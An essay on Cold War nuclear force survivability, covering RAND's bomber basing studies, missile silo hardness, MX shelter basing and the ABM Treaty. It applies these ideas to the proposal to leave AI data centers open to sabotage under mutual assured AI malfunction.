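# Nuclear Force Survivability and the Protection of AI Data Centers

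## Bomber bases and the problem of surviving a first strike

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that holds many thousands of specialized chips, along with the power and cooling to run them. Companies use data centers for training runs, the long computations on many chips at once that produce AI models, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do work. The finished model consists of its model weights, a file of numbers that its owner can copy to another site, but the chips and buildings can't be copied that way and are large, fixed and costly. Some strategists now ask whether states should protect data centers as the United States protected its nuclear forces in the Cold War, while others would deliberately leave them open to sabotage. Both sides draw on ideas that American analysts developed in the 1950s, when they were studying where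 to base bombers.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making it look worse to an opponent than holding back. In the early 1950s American deterrence rested on the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that flew the nuclear bombers. The danger was a first strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before he can use them. A country that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with great damage has a second-strike capability. The Air Force had several ways to get one. Hardening put bombers in concrete shelters, so that a given explosion did less damage to them. Dispersal spread them over many bases, so that no single attack destroyed most of them. Active defense used fighters, missiles and jammers to stop attackers on their way in. Unlike a city or a factory, a bomber could also leave if it had enough warning.

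### Where to base the bombers

In May 1951 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force, asked Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, to study how SAC should base itself overseas. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, describes the plan he started from. In a crisis, SAC's bombers would leave about 30 bases in the United States for roughly 70 installations abroad, half of them large operating bases and half for refueling. Congress had already appropriated $3.5 billion in a single year for bases at home and overseas. The overseas bases were attractive because most American bombers could not reach Soviet targets and return without refueling, and tankers were expensive.

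Wohlstetter worked with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz. They compared the plan with alternatives that kept the bombers at home and extended their range by refueling, either on the ground overseas or in the air. For each base they measured the distances to the targets, to good entry points into Soviet territory, to supplies in the United States, and to Soviet airfields. From these they worked out what it would cost to extend the bombers' range and run the bases, how many bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down, and how many an attack would catch on the ground. They combined these figures to calculate the cost of delivering a given amount of destruction after a Soviet attack, rather than the cost of getting an undisturbed bomber to its target. The overseas bases did badly on this measure because they were close to the Soviet Union, so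 Soviet bombers could reach them easily and with little warning.

In a 1968 letter that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter recalled that the study had shown deadly results from as few as 30 bombs of 40 kilotons each. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 bombs, many of them far larger. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States in peace and war, using austere overseas fields mainly for refueling, and doing some refueling in the air. This system cost less, gave more warning and let the bombers route around Soviet defenses. The Air Force resisted at first, and it took more than 90 briefings to win over the planners. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion, so the full report, R-266 of April 1954, called the old plan the "formerly programmed" system.

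### Shelters

Distance bought time against bombers. It would buy almost none against an intercontinental missile, which the team thought the Soviet Union might have by about 1960. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, estimated that some 150 missiles could destroy over 80 percent of SAC's bombers, with at most three minutes of radar warning. They saw one weakness to exploit, which was that early missiles would be inaccurate. The standard measure of inaccuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half the shots land. If LR is the lethal radius, the distance at which the explosion still destroys the target, then the chance that one arriving missile destroys it is

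P = 1 − (1/2)^((LR/CEP)²)

A 500-kiloton bomb wrecks an unsheltered bomber within about 17,400 feet. With a CEP of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, P is a little under one half. An underground shelter that resists a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch (psi) costs roughly $567,000 and shrinks the lethal radius to 3,600 feet. P drops much faster than the radius does, to about 3 percent, because the formula squares the ratio of lethal radius to CEP.

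Wohlstetter and Hoffman then assumed a generous budget for the attacker, equal to three years' spending on SAC's medium bombers and enough to buy a salvo of about 300 missiles. If every missile worked, the salvo would destroy 30 percent of the bombers in 55-psi shelters. It would destroy about 2 percent in a much tougher type of shelter that would be destroyed only if it lay within the bomb's crater, though nobody yet knew what such a shelter would cost or whether engineers could build it. Spreading the aircraft around a base without sheltering them would cut losses by a third at best.

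This protection depends on the enemy's weapons missing their targets. A 25-megaton bomb dropped from a manned bomber with a CEP of 1,500 feet would destroy about 33 of the 65 aircraft even on the toughest base in the study. The paper also predicted that missiles would improve, and estimated that the shelters would be useful until about the end of the 1960s.

The team's next report, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (R-290, 1956), covered both bombers and missiles. The analysis began with maps of how an intelligent attacker might strike. In one scenario set in 1956, 148 Soviet bombers, about a fifth of the estimated force, flew in low through gaps in the radar network. Average warning was about 30 minutes, but SAC needed many hours to get most of its bombers ready for combat. The attack destroyed 95 percent of SAC's aircraft. A sneak raid by only 56 bombers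 still destroyed or damaged 86 percent of SAC's bombers.

No single remedy worked. Dispersal helped a little, because attacking more bases took a bigger raid, which was easier to detect. Even the proposed dispersal to 330 bases would have been inadequate, since the Soviet Union could add bombs more cheaply than the United States could add bases. Local defense missiles could be jammed or overwhelmed, and their crews would hesitate to fire at an aircraft that might be their own. Shelters did far better against missiles. With 200-psi protection, the number of one-megaton missiles needed to destroy 80 percent of the force rose from 250 to 16,800. But a mixed attack could defeat the shelters, because missile fallout would keep the crews inside until bombers arrived with bigger, more accurate weapons. For the aircraft to escape in time, the shelters also needed earlier warning and water systems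 to wash fallout off the pavement.

RAND settled on about fifty measures costing $3.4 billion over six years, or about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. Spent on aircraft instead, the same money would buy 90 more B-52 bombers and 60 tankers, and raise the number of places the enemy had to hit from 55 to 61. After a joint attack, with none of its bombers on alert, this larger force could destroy at most about 8 percent of its urban targets. With the protective measures, over 80 percent of the bombers would survive the attack. The 5 percent is a planning estimate, based partly on shelters that existed only as designs, but protection would still be the better use of the money even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

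### Six hurdles

These studies were secret, but Wohlstetter (1958) made the argument public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He disputed the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Rovere was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand any explosion unless they were inside its crater, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

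Matching the enemy's stockpile does not ensure that a force will survive a first strike. Planners can infer very little about how many weapons will be left after an attack from the number they had before it, and one old bomber can destroy a whole airfield of new ones. The attacker also has a cost advantage. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while the missile that could eliminate it cost $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker's cost advantage was about ten to one.

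A retaliatory force must also do more than survive. It has to clear six hurdles in a row, which the table lists. The percentages in one column are illustrative, not Wohlstetter's, and are based on 80 percent of the bombers clearing each hurdle.

| Hurdle | What can go wrong | Bombers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime, safely and within budget | Accidents, false alarms, running costs | 800 |
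| Survive the enemy's attack | Too little warning, soft or crowded bases | 640 |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | Jammed radio, destroyed command centers | 512 |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Lost tankers and refueling bases | 410 |
| Get through active defenses | Fighters, surface-to-air missiles | 328 |
| Destroy the target | Shelters, dispersal, evacuation | 262 |

Each 80 percent applies only to the bombers that cleared the earlier hurdles, so the shares multiply, and 0.8 to the sixth power is about 0.26. About three bombers in four therefore fail to complete the retaliation, even though each of the six steps is fairly likely to succeed. An enemy who has studied the force will not spread his effort evenly across the steps. If he cuts survival on the ground from 80 percent to 20, only about 66 bombers out of 1,000 complete their mission. A failure in the order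 to retaliate is worse still, because that step tends to be all or nothing, and no bombers retaliate if the order never goes out.

Money spent on one hurdle is also unavailable for the others, and solving one problem can worsen another. Keeping a third of the bombers in the air would protect them well, but the expense would leave the Air Force with fewer bombers, and a small force fares worse against fighters and missiles. Submarines hide well but are hard to reach by radio. Bases near the Soviet Union solve the fuel problem, but the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield there as at intercontinental range. A force that clears every other hurdle can still fail at the last one, the target's shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the city had good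 blast shelters.

### Why a vulnerable force tempts both sides

Wohlstetter also argued that a force that cannot survive a first strike makes war more likely, because both its owner and its enemy are tempted to strike first.

Suppose each side could destroy the other's bombers by striking first. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where the man who waits probably dies. Soviet leaders see that they could destroy the unprotected American bombers in one strike and have little to fear in return. American leaders know this, and know that their bombers are useful only if they take off before the strike lands, so an odd radar signal that a secure force could wait out becomes a reason to launch. Soviet leaders can guess this, which gives them another reason to strike quickly. War could start this way even if neither side wanted it. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote in 1954 that a fragile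 Strategic Air Command would leave both countries "trigger happy".

Protecting the American bombers eases both pressures. A Soviet first strike gains little if it can't prevent retaliation, and the Americans can wait until they are sure of an attack because they lose little by waiting. Wohlstetter's example was the "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers take off on an uncertain warning and turn back at a set point unless they receive a definite order to go on. If the alarm is false and a radio fails, the bomber still comes home. Under the opposite rule, in which bombers keep going unless recalled, a few would sooner or later miss the message and go on to start a war by themselves.

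Sheltered American bombers can still strike first, so if Soviet bombers sit in the open, Soviet leaders have as much reason to be nervous as before. Both sides can be reassured only if both protect their forces. RAND said that both could, and that neither could then be sure of disarming the other. Wohlstetter also warned that missiles stationed close to the Soviet Union that could deliver a first strike but not survive one would look like preparations for an attack. He conceded that some protective measures, such as keeping forces more alert, dispersed and mobile, raise the risk of an accident even as they lower the risk of a deliberate attack.

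### What the Soviets could do and what they meant to do

P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and a pioneer of wartime operations research, thought the analysis lacked imagination. In a 1962 passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, he complained that Wohlstetter dwelt on the circumstances in which nuclear aggression would be sane, and had never imagined giving the order himself. His objection reflects a broader one, that RAND's analysts asked what Soviet aircraft and missiles could do and assumed Soviet leaders as bold and clever as the map exercises allowed, rather than asking what weapons those leaders had or what they wanted. The "missile gap" seems to support this criticism, since the large Soviet lead in missiles that John F. Kennedy and others predicted for the early 1960s never appeared.

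Wohlstetter had a good answer on the missile gap. He disliked the phrase at the time because it compared forces before an attack, a habit he had been arguing against. In the 1968 letter he pointed out that, in R-290's analysis, Soviet manned bombers alone could destroy the force planned for 1961, so its findings did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had.

RAND said in 1956 that it did not think an attack was imminent, but it worried that intentions depend on the alternatives. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt spreading through its satellite states, might come to see a surprise attack as the lesser risk. The report's example was Japan in 1941. At a US Army staff conference on November 26, participants judged that attacking would be too hazardous for the Japanese. Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 for or against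 them. They mostly thought the odds were against them, but went ahead anyway. A government can also change its mind in weeks, while RAND expected three years to pass between a decision to protect the bombers and any substantial improvement.

This deals with the missile gap better than it deals with Blackett. Wohlstetter himself wrote in the 1968 letter that the Soviet bombers of the mid-1950s were even more concentrated and vulnerable than the American ones, and that neither side had a second-strike capability. Those conditions closely matched the gun duel, yet neither side attacked. Perhaps leaders on both sides feared even a handful of bombs on their cities, which is roughly what Blackett would have expected. Or perhaps no crisis in those years pushed either side hard enough. One peaceful decade is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. But RAND's protective measures cost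 only about 5 percent of the budget for the bombers and their defense, so a government could find them worth buying even if it thought war unlikely.

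## Missile silos, multiple shelters and submarines

Wohlstetter and Hoffman had expected bomber shelters to lose most of their value by about 1970, as Soviet missiles became more accurate. By then the United States also relied heavily on missiles, which were as easy to destroy in the open as parked bombers. The Air Force put its Minuteman missiles in silos, concrete shafts in the ground with heavy doors. Later it proposed to shuffle a bigger missile, the MX, among thousands of shelters. The Navy put missiles in submarines. An attacker needed accuracy to defeat silos, more warheads to defeat shelters, and a way to find submarines.

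### Hardness and accuracy

A silo's hardness is the overpressure it can withstand, meaning the pressure of a blast wave above normal air pressure, in psi. Hardness and the yield of the explosion together determine the lethal radius (LR). The chance that one warhead destroys the silo depends on LR and the attacker's CEP, by the same formula as for the bomber shelters:

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If LR equals CEP, P is one half, because half the warheads land within that distance of the aim point.

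Close to a large explosion, overpressure rises in proportion to the yield and falls with the cube of the distance. LR therefore scales with the cube root of the ratio of yield to hardness, so a silo must be eight times as hard to halve it. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder 2024) gives a longer formula that also covers softer targets, but the cube root is accurate enough for silos.

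If LR is 300 meters and CEP is 200 meters, the ratio is 1.5, its square is 2.25, and P is about 0.79. If a second warhead's errors are independent of the first's, the silo survives both with probability 0.21², so the pair destroys it with probability 0.96. The table shows what happens when the defender hardens the silo and the attacker then improves missile guidance.

| Case | LR (m) | CEP (m) | P, one warhead | P, two warheads |
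|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original silo | 300 | 200 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Silo eight times as hard | 150 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Same hard silo, CEP halved | 150 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

An attacker can cancel an eightfold increase in silo hardness by halving the CEP of his missiles or by using warheads with eight times the yield.

Hardening a silo helps against a missile of fixed accuracy, but better accuracy can cancel the benefit, which is roughly what happened to Minuteman. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives one American warhead a 97 percent chance of destroying a 300-psi silo, but only 59 percent at 2,000 psi and 26 percent at 10,000. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, estimate the hardness of the 1,000 Minuteman silos at about 2,000 psi, which gave a half-megaton Soviet warhead a lethal radius of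 about 300 meters. With a CEP of one kilometer, such a warhead would have had a 6 percent chance of destroying its silo. But in late 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much better guidance system, and its newer missiles had an estimated CEP of 250 meters. One warhead then had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, and two had an 86 percent chance. To get back to 6 percent, the Air Force would have had to make the silos 64 times as hard, or about 128,000 psi. Snyder puts the limit for modern silos at a few thousand psi.

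The attacker also gained from missiles that carried several warheads, each of which could be aimed separately. A Soviet missile with ten warheads could send two at each of five silos. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) expected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union could destroy over 90 percent of America's 1,054 land-based missiles with about a third of its own land-based warheads.

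These figures hold only for a nearly flawless attack. Bunn and Tsipis thought Soviet missiles were probably about 75 percent reliable, which lowers the two-warhead figure from 86 to 72 percent. The errors might also not be independent. If Soviet maps misplace a whole missile field, or a strong wind blows across it, all the warheads aimed there miss in the same direction. The first explosions can also wreck or deflect the warheads that arrive after them, which planners call fratricide. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident of destroying much more than half the missiles. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a report for Congress, presents the opposing argument that twenty years of satellite measurements and test flights had quantified most of these errors. Those who held this view also argued that Soviet leaders' beliefs about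 the silos mattered more than American calculations.

Losing its silos would not have disarmed the United States, because its land-based missiles carried only about a quarter of its strategic warheads. Submarines and bombers carried the rest. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, argued that the United States might still not dare to retaliate, because the Soviet Union would have enough weapons left to destroy American cities. His critics, whose case Leitenberg summarizes, answered that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. The critics seem right, since Soviet leaders would have been risking their country on a guess about whether an American president would retaliate. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft accepted that one part of the force could be vulnerable as long as the other parts were secure. Snyder says the United States mostly settled the matter "by doing nothing".

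### 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

In 1976 Congress said that the MX missile must have a survivable base on land. President Carter's 1979 plan, which was never carried out, would have given each of 200 missiles its own cluster of 23 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, 4,600 in all. The Air Force would have secretly moved each missile among the shelters in its cluster. Time's *Or, how the Pentagon plans to protect its nuclear missiles* described shelters about 6,000 feet apart, far enough that one warhead would probably not destroy two.

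An MX missile carried ten warheads, and one or two Soviet warheads could destroy all ten if the missile sat in a silo whose position the Soviet Union knew. If the missile was hidden among 23 shelters, the Soviet Union would need at least 23 warheads to destroy the same ten, or 46 to aim two at each shelter. Supporters of the plan told Congress that a Soviet first strike would therefore use up more of the attacker's force than it destroyed.

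This protection appears only once there are more shelters than attacking warheads, so a government that runs out of money halfway through building the system gets almost no protection. Medalia gives an example with 2,700 Soviet warheads, each with an 85 percent chance of destroying the shelter it is aimed at, and one MX missile for every 23 shelters. If the United States builds 1,350 shelters, the Soviet Union can aim two warheads at each, and only about one of the 59 missiles survives. With 2,700 shelters, about 18 of 117 missiles survive. With 4,600, the Soviet Union has to leave 1,900 shelters untargeted, and about 100 of the 200 missiles survive.

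The Soviet Union could also add warheads. Soule and Davison estimated the cost of a somewhat different version, with vertical shelters, that would leave 1,000 American warheads after an attack. It would cost $27 billion if a treaty limited the Soviet Union to 3,900 warheads to use against it, $35 billion if the Soviet Union had 5,928, and $63 billion if it had 23,000. By their figures, an extra shelter cost up to $2.5 million, and one more Soviet warhead could offset it. American planners would also have had to guess the size of the Soviet force years ahead. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that nobody could predict the system's final size or cost.

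The plan also depended on secrecy. If Soviet sensors could tell a full shelter from an empty one, the Soviet Union would have to hit only 200 shelters rather than 4,600. A missile gives off heat, sound, chemical traces and magnetic signals, and shakes the ground when it moves. The Air Force planned to put a 500,000-pound decoy of steel and concrete in every shelter that had no missile. Whenever the transporter visited one shelter, it would stop at all 23, so that an observer could not tell where it had left the missile. American experts would keep looking for flaws in the concealment and fixing them, but they could never be sure that Soviet experts had not found one they had missed. Supporters replied that Soviet leaders could not be sure they had located the missiles, and would be risking their country if they were wrong.

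The SALT II agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, limited the number of missile launchers. Soviet satellites therefore had to be able to count the American missiles without finding out where each one was. The Air Force proposed to assemble the missiles in a designated area, move them slowly along a special road, and then block the entrance to each cluster of shelters with a mound of earth that took at least a day to move. The shelters would also have ports that crews could open to show satellites that a cluster held no more than one missile, though GAO thought the ports were probably unnecessary. Inspection complicated a system that depended on concealment, but the United States could hardly do without the treaty's limits on Soviet warheads, because without them it might have to keep building shelters indefinitely.

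People in Utah and Nevada objected as well. The Air Force said it would close only 33 square miles to the public, but Time's *Mormon leaders protest* described 9,000 miles of new roads and installations spread over an area about the size of New Jersey. The Mormon church came out against the plan in May 1981, which mattered a good deal because about 70 percent of Utah's people were Mormons. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981) warned that so many missiles in one region might invite an attack, and that the people there would bear far more than their share of the deaths. Church leaders also worried about scarce water and the arrival of tens of thousands of temporary workers.

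President Reagan canceled the shelters on October 2, 1981. He said that however many shelters the United States built, the Soviet Union could build more missiles faster and just as cheaply (Reagan Library, 1981). He planned to put a limited number of MX missiles in existing silos and harden the silos, though he admitted that hardening was "not permanent" because Soviet accuracy would improve. He denied that Paul Laxalt, a Nevada senator and a friend, had persuaded him. A year later, he put the cost of the shelter plan at $40 to $50 billion and also cited the burden on westerners' land and water (Reagan Library, 1982).

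Reagan's claim that the shelters would be just as vulnerable as the silos goes too far, though he had a point about the race between shelters and warheads. Even if the United States had lost that race, the Soviet Union would have had to use thousands of warheads, and Soule and Davison noted that warheads used on empty shelters could not also hit cities. The Emerald's *Brass blasts stationary MX* (1981) reported that General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had testified that Reagan approved the new program over Jones's objections. The alternatives had problems too. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) found five workable ways to base the missile, all with serious risks, high costs or other large drawbacks.

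### Submarines and mobile missiles

A submarine at sea has the concealment that the shelters were supposed to provide, and the Navy does not have to build thousands of decoys. Extra warheads do not help an attacker who can't find it. Soule and Davison thought that the Soviet Union could defeat the shelters by building more of the weapons it already had, but that only a technological breakthrough could threaten the submarines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that an attacker who finds a submarine must still track it until a ship or aircraft with a suitable weapon comes within range.

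Besides poor radio contact, submarines in the early 1980s were limited by the inaccuracy of their missiles. A missile's guidance system needs its position and speed at launch, which are harder to determine exactly on a moving submarine than in a silo. Bunn and Tsipis considered this one reason why submarine missiles were still too inaccurate to destroy silos. Their inaccuracy was arguably an advantage for deterrence, since the missiles could be used to retaliate against cities but not to disarm the other side. Later submarine missiles were much more accurate.

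Missiles on trucks or trains also rely on movement to survive. In a comparison of American and Soviet missile basing in *Science & Global Security*, Hobson judged mobile missiles stable if they were scattered at random over large areas. But one to three missile submarines could destroy, with little warning, a 500-warhead force concentrated at known garrisons.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* summarizes their worry that robots and artificial intelligence could track mobile missiles in real time and guide fast, accurate strikes against them.

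Conventional weapons are now a problem for silos too. In a study that the journal corrected in 2025, Snyder calculates that an American cruise missile with a conventional warhead would typically have well over a 90 percent chance of destroying a missile in its silo. These cruise missiles have a CEP of about three meters, so by the formula, a warhead that can destroy its target from five and a half meters away has a 90 percent chance of doing so. Snyder finds that a warhead that burrows into the ground before exploding can destroy a missile from that distance by shaking it inside the silo. An attacker would still need many cruise missiles, and they would have to get past air defenses.

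This does not mean that a first strike would now disarm a large nuclear power. An older study, Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, estimated that about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack, and that American forces would do somewhat better against a Russian one. Better accuracy has increased the vulnerability of fixed silos the most. The survival of submarines and scattered mobile missiles depends mainly on whether the attacker can find them, and evidence about that is much scarcer because governments keep their tracking abilities secret.

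### Missile fields, cities and the ABM Treaty

The Air Force put most of its Minuteman silos in thinly populated parts of the northern plains. The northern position brought Soviet targets within range, and Soule and Davison noted that the missiles would need a longer range if they moved to the Southwest. An attack on 1,000 silos might involve 2,000 warheads exploding on or near the ground, so an attack on silos beside a city would also be an attack on the city. Putting the silos far from cities lets an attacker strike the missiles and spare the cities, which leaves both governments with something to lose and a reason to stop.

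However, distance doesn't prevent fallout, which the wind could carry across much of the country, and it shifts the danger onto the people who live near the missiles. An opponent of the MX told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the shelter plan would have turned a rural area of no interest to Soviet planners into their number one target.

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against long-range missiles, which left most of their cities undefended. Each country could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. Both countries continued to harden and hide their own missiles.

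American planners had reached this position partly by comparing costs. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) describes a study he led as an Air Force general in the 1960s, which covered protections ranging from fallout shelters to missile defenses. It found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them with a larger attack, for less money than the protection had cost. American policy then turned from limiting the damage of a war toward ensuring that the United States could retaliate.

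Defending cities can also make a first strike more tempting. Suppose a country can shoot down 100 warheads and its opponent has 2,000. The defense would help little against a full attack, but if the country struck first and destroyed 95 percent of the opponent's warheads, it could stop the 100 that remained. Knowing this, the opponent has reason to build more weapons or, in a crisis, to use them early. Defending a missile field does not create this problem, because it protects the ability to retaliate and leaves the owner's cities exposed. When each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, the condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Supporters of the treaty thought this made war less likely, for much the same reason that Wohlstetter wanted both sides to protect their bombers.

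In practice the treaty also limited the defense of missiles, since one or two small sites could not cover a force as large as the planned MX force. Opponents of the shelter plan feared that it would eventually need interceptors and that the United States would then abandon the treaty to build them.

Critics of the treaty objected that it left whole populations dependent on an opponent's good judgment. A threat to retaliate cannot stop a missile launched by accident, or deter a leader who isn't afraid of retaliation. In *The Star Wars Speech* of March 1983, Reagan proposed a defense that he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called the idea "insane". Reagan said he was not seeking military superiority, but Soviet planners could not rely on that, since a defense that effective would also protect a country that struck first. The critics'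 case is stronger for accidents and very small attacks, because a defense that can stop only a few missiles is little threat to an arsenal of thousands.

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states. Kent's cost comparison is a weaker objection to defenses against these states, because a state with a few missiles may not be able to afford enough to overwhelm the defense. Russia still objects to American missile defenses and, according to Snyder, has insisted since 2011 that any new arms agreement cover them as well as the long-range conventional weapons that could threaten its silos.

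## The proposal to keep AI data centers open to sabotage

The ABM Treaty left cities exposed in order to make a first strike less tempting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes similarly leaving the most advanced AI projects open to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry that the first country to have superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might find a way to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals, and that a country that lost control of it might endanger everyone.

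Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore expect governments to sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A government would begin with espionage and covert interference. If those failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then perhaps to missiles, and as a last resort to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger they name is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design their own successors without human researchers. A government that expects its rivals to stop such a project has little reason to start one. They argue that this standoff exists by default, because large AI projects are easy to find and damage, and that governments should preserve it.

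### Burying a data center

Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so a government might build one deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would fail. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which could have bought chips. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat from under a mountain would be a hard engineering problem at this scale. The site would also be difficult to expand, and burying it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees. Since the digging would take years, rivals would have time to sabotage the site before it opened.

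The Air Force had an easier job burying Minuteman missiles, because a silo holds one missile, which needs little power or cooling and can stay there for decades, while AI chips go out of date within a few years. The delay is probably the most serious of these problems, because a project that starts several years late may lose the AI race. The cost matters less to a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Burial would not stop hackers or insiders, but it could still make missiles much less useful to an attacker.

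The closest thing to a real test is the American attack on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain. On June 21, 2025, stealth bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and another enrichment plant, Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). Each bomb weighed 30,000 pounds. Fortune (2025) reported an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. The White House insisted that the result was "total obliteration". On July 2 the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, put it at "many years".

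All these estimates cover Iran's whole program, not just Fordow, and they have been hard to check. Unnamed officials told CNN that Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact. But CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* recounts that Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought it "extremely unlikely" that any had survived at the three sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites by that November.

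The officials who spoke to CNN also said the strikes had not destroyed Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Containers of uranium, like files of model weights, can be moved out of a buried site before an attack much more easily than centrifuges or AI chips.

Burial did not keep Fordow safe from the United States, but it meant that only a country with very large bombs and the aircraft to carry them could attack it from the air, and even that country was left unsure how much it had destroyed. Satellite images in ynet's *העבודות באתר האיראני הסודי, והחשש* (2026), an Israeli news report from July, showed almost no activity at Fordow but continued work at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeper underground site. By September the Pentagon was hurrying to test weapons that might penetrate deeper than the bombs it had used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military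 options* (2026). This is only weak evidence about data centers, because a large one needs far more power and cooling than an enrichment plant, so an attacker might be able to stop its work without reaching the chips.

### A silo or a city

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rival governments reach understandings not to fortify their AI projects, on the model of the ABM Treaty. They also recommend putting large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with their missile silos, so that a strike on a data center would not endanger a city.

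These recommendations rest on different comparisons. The United States hardened its silos to preserve its ability to retaliate, but left its cities exposed as a restraint on both sides. Under MAIM, a data center is more like a city because its exposure restrains its owner, but the siting advice is based on a comparison to silos.

| | Missile silo | City under the ABM Treaty | Data center under MAIM |
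|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner protect it? | Yes, by hardening | No | No |
| What does an attacker gain by destroying it? | Less retaliation | Very little | A halt or delay to a project he fears |
| When would he attack? | In a first strike | In retaliation | Before the project succeeds |

The two comparisons lead to compatible practical advice. A remote site protects the neighbors whether or not it is hardened, so governments could agree to both measures at once.

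Nuclear deterrence poorly explains why nobody would attack a remote data center. Destroying a Soviet city would have gained the United States almost nothing and brought retaliation, so the threat was useful only as long as nobody carried it out. A country that destroys a rival's data center, however, stops something it fears, so it has a reason to attack first. Building the data center in a desert also removes one of the best reasons to hold back, the deaths of people nearby. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the remote sites as places that rivals could target "safely".

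Supporters of MAIM could count this as an advantage, because a threat of sabotage works only if the other side believes it. But if an attack is easy enough for the threat to be believable, a state may also launch one by mistake, perhaps against a data center that only answers customers' requests. Hendrycks and his coauthors recognize this danger and want governments to find ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. That will be hard from a distance, since many of the same chips can do both training and inference.

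### Deterrence without a second strike

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM doesn't meet them in the same way. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps with no obvious point at which to react. Nuclear powers could also count on enough weapons surviving a first strike to retaliate, whereas sabotage might fail because a government could hide an AI project, distribute it over many sites or harden it. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could reject MAIM, harden its data centers, threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them, and conceal its progress. They admit this would be risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on what would trigger an attack.

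A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that all current large-scale AI projects are vulnerable to severe disruption, and that governments should try to preserve this vulnerability even if technology makes AI easier to disperse or harden. This at least explains why someone who argues that fortification fails would also want an agreement against it, since the agreement would matter if burial became practical later.

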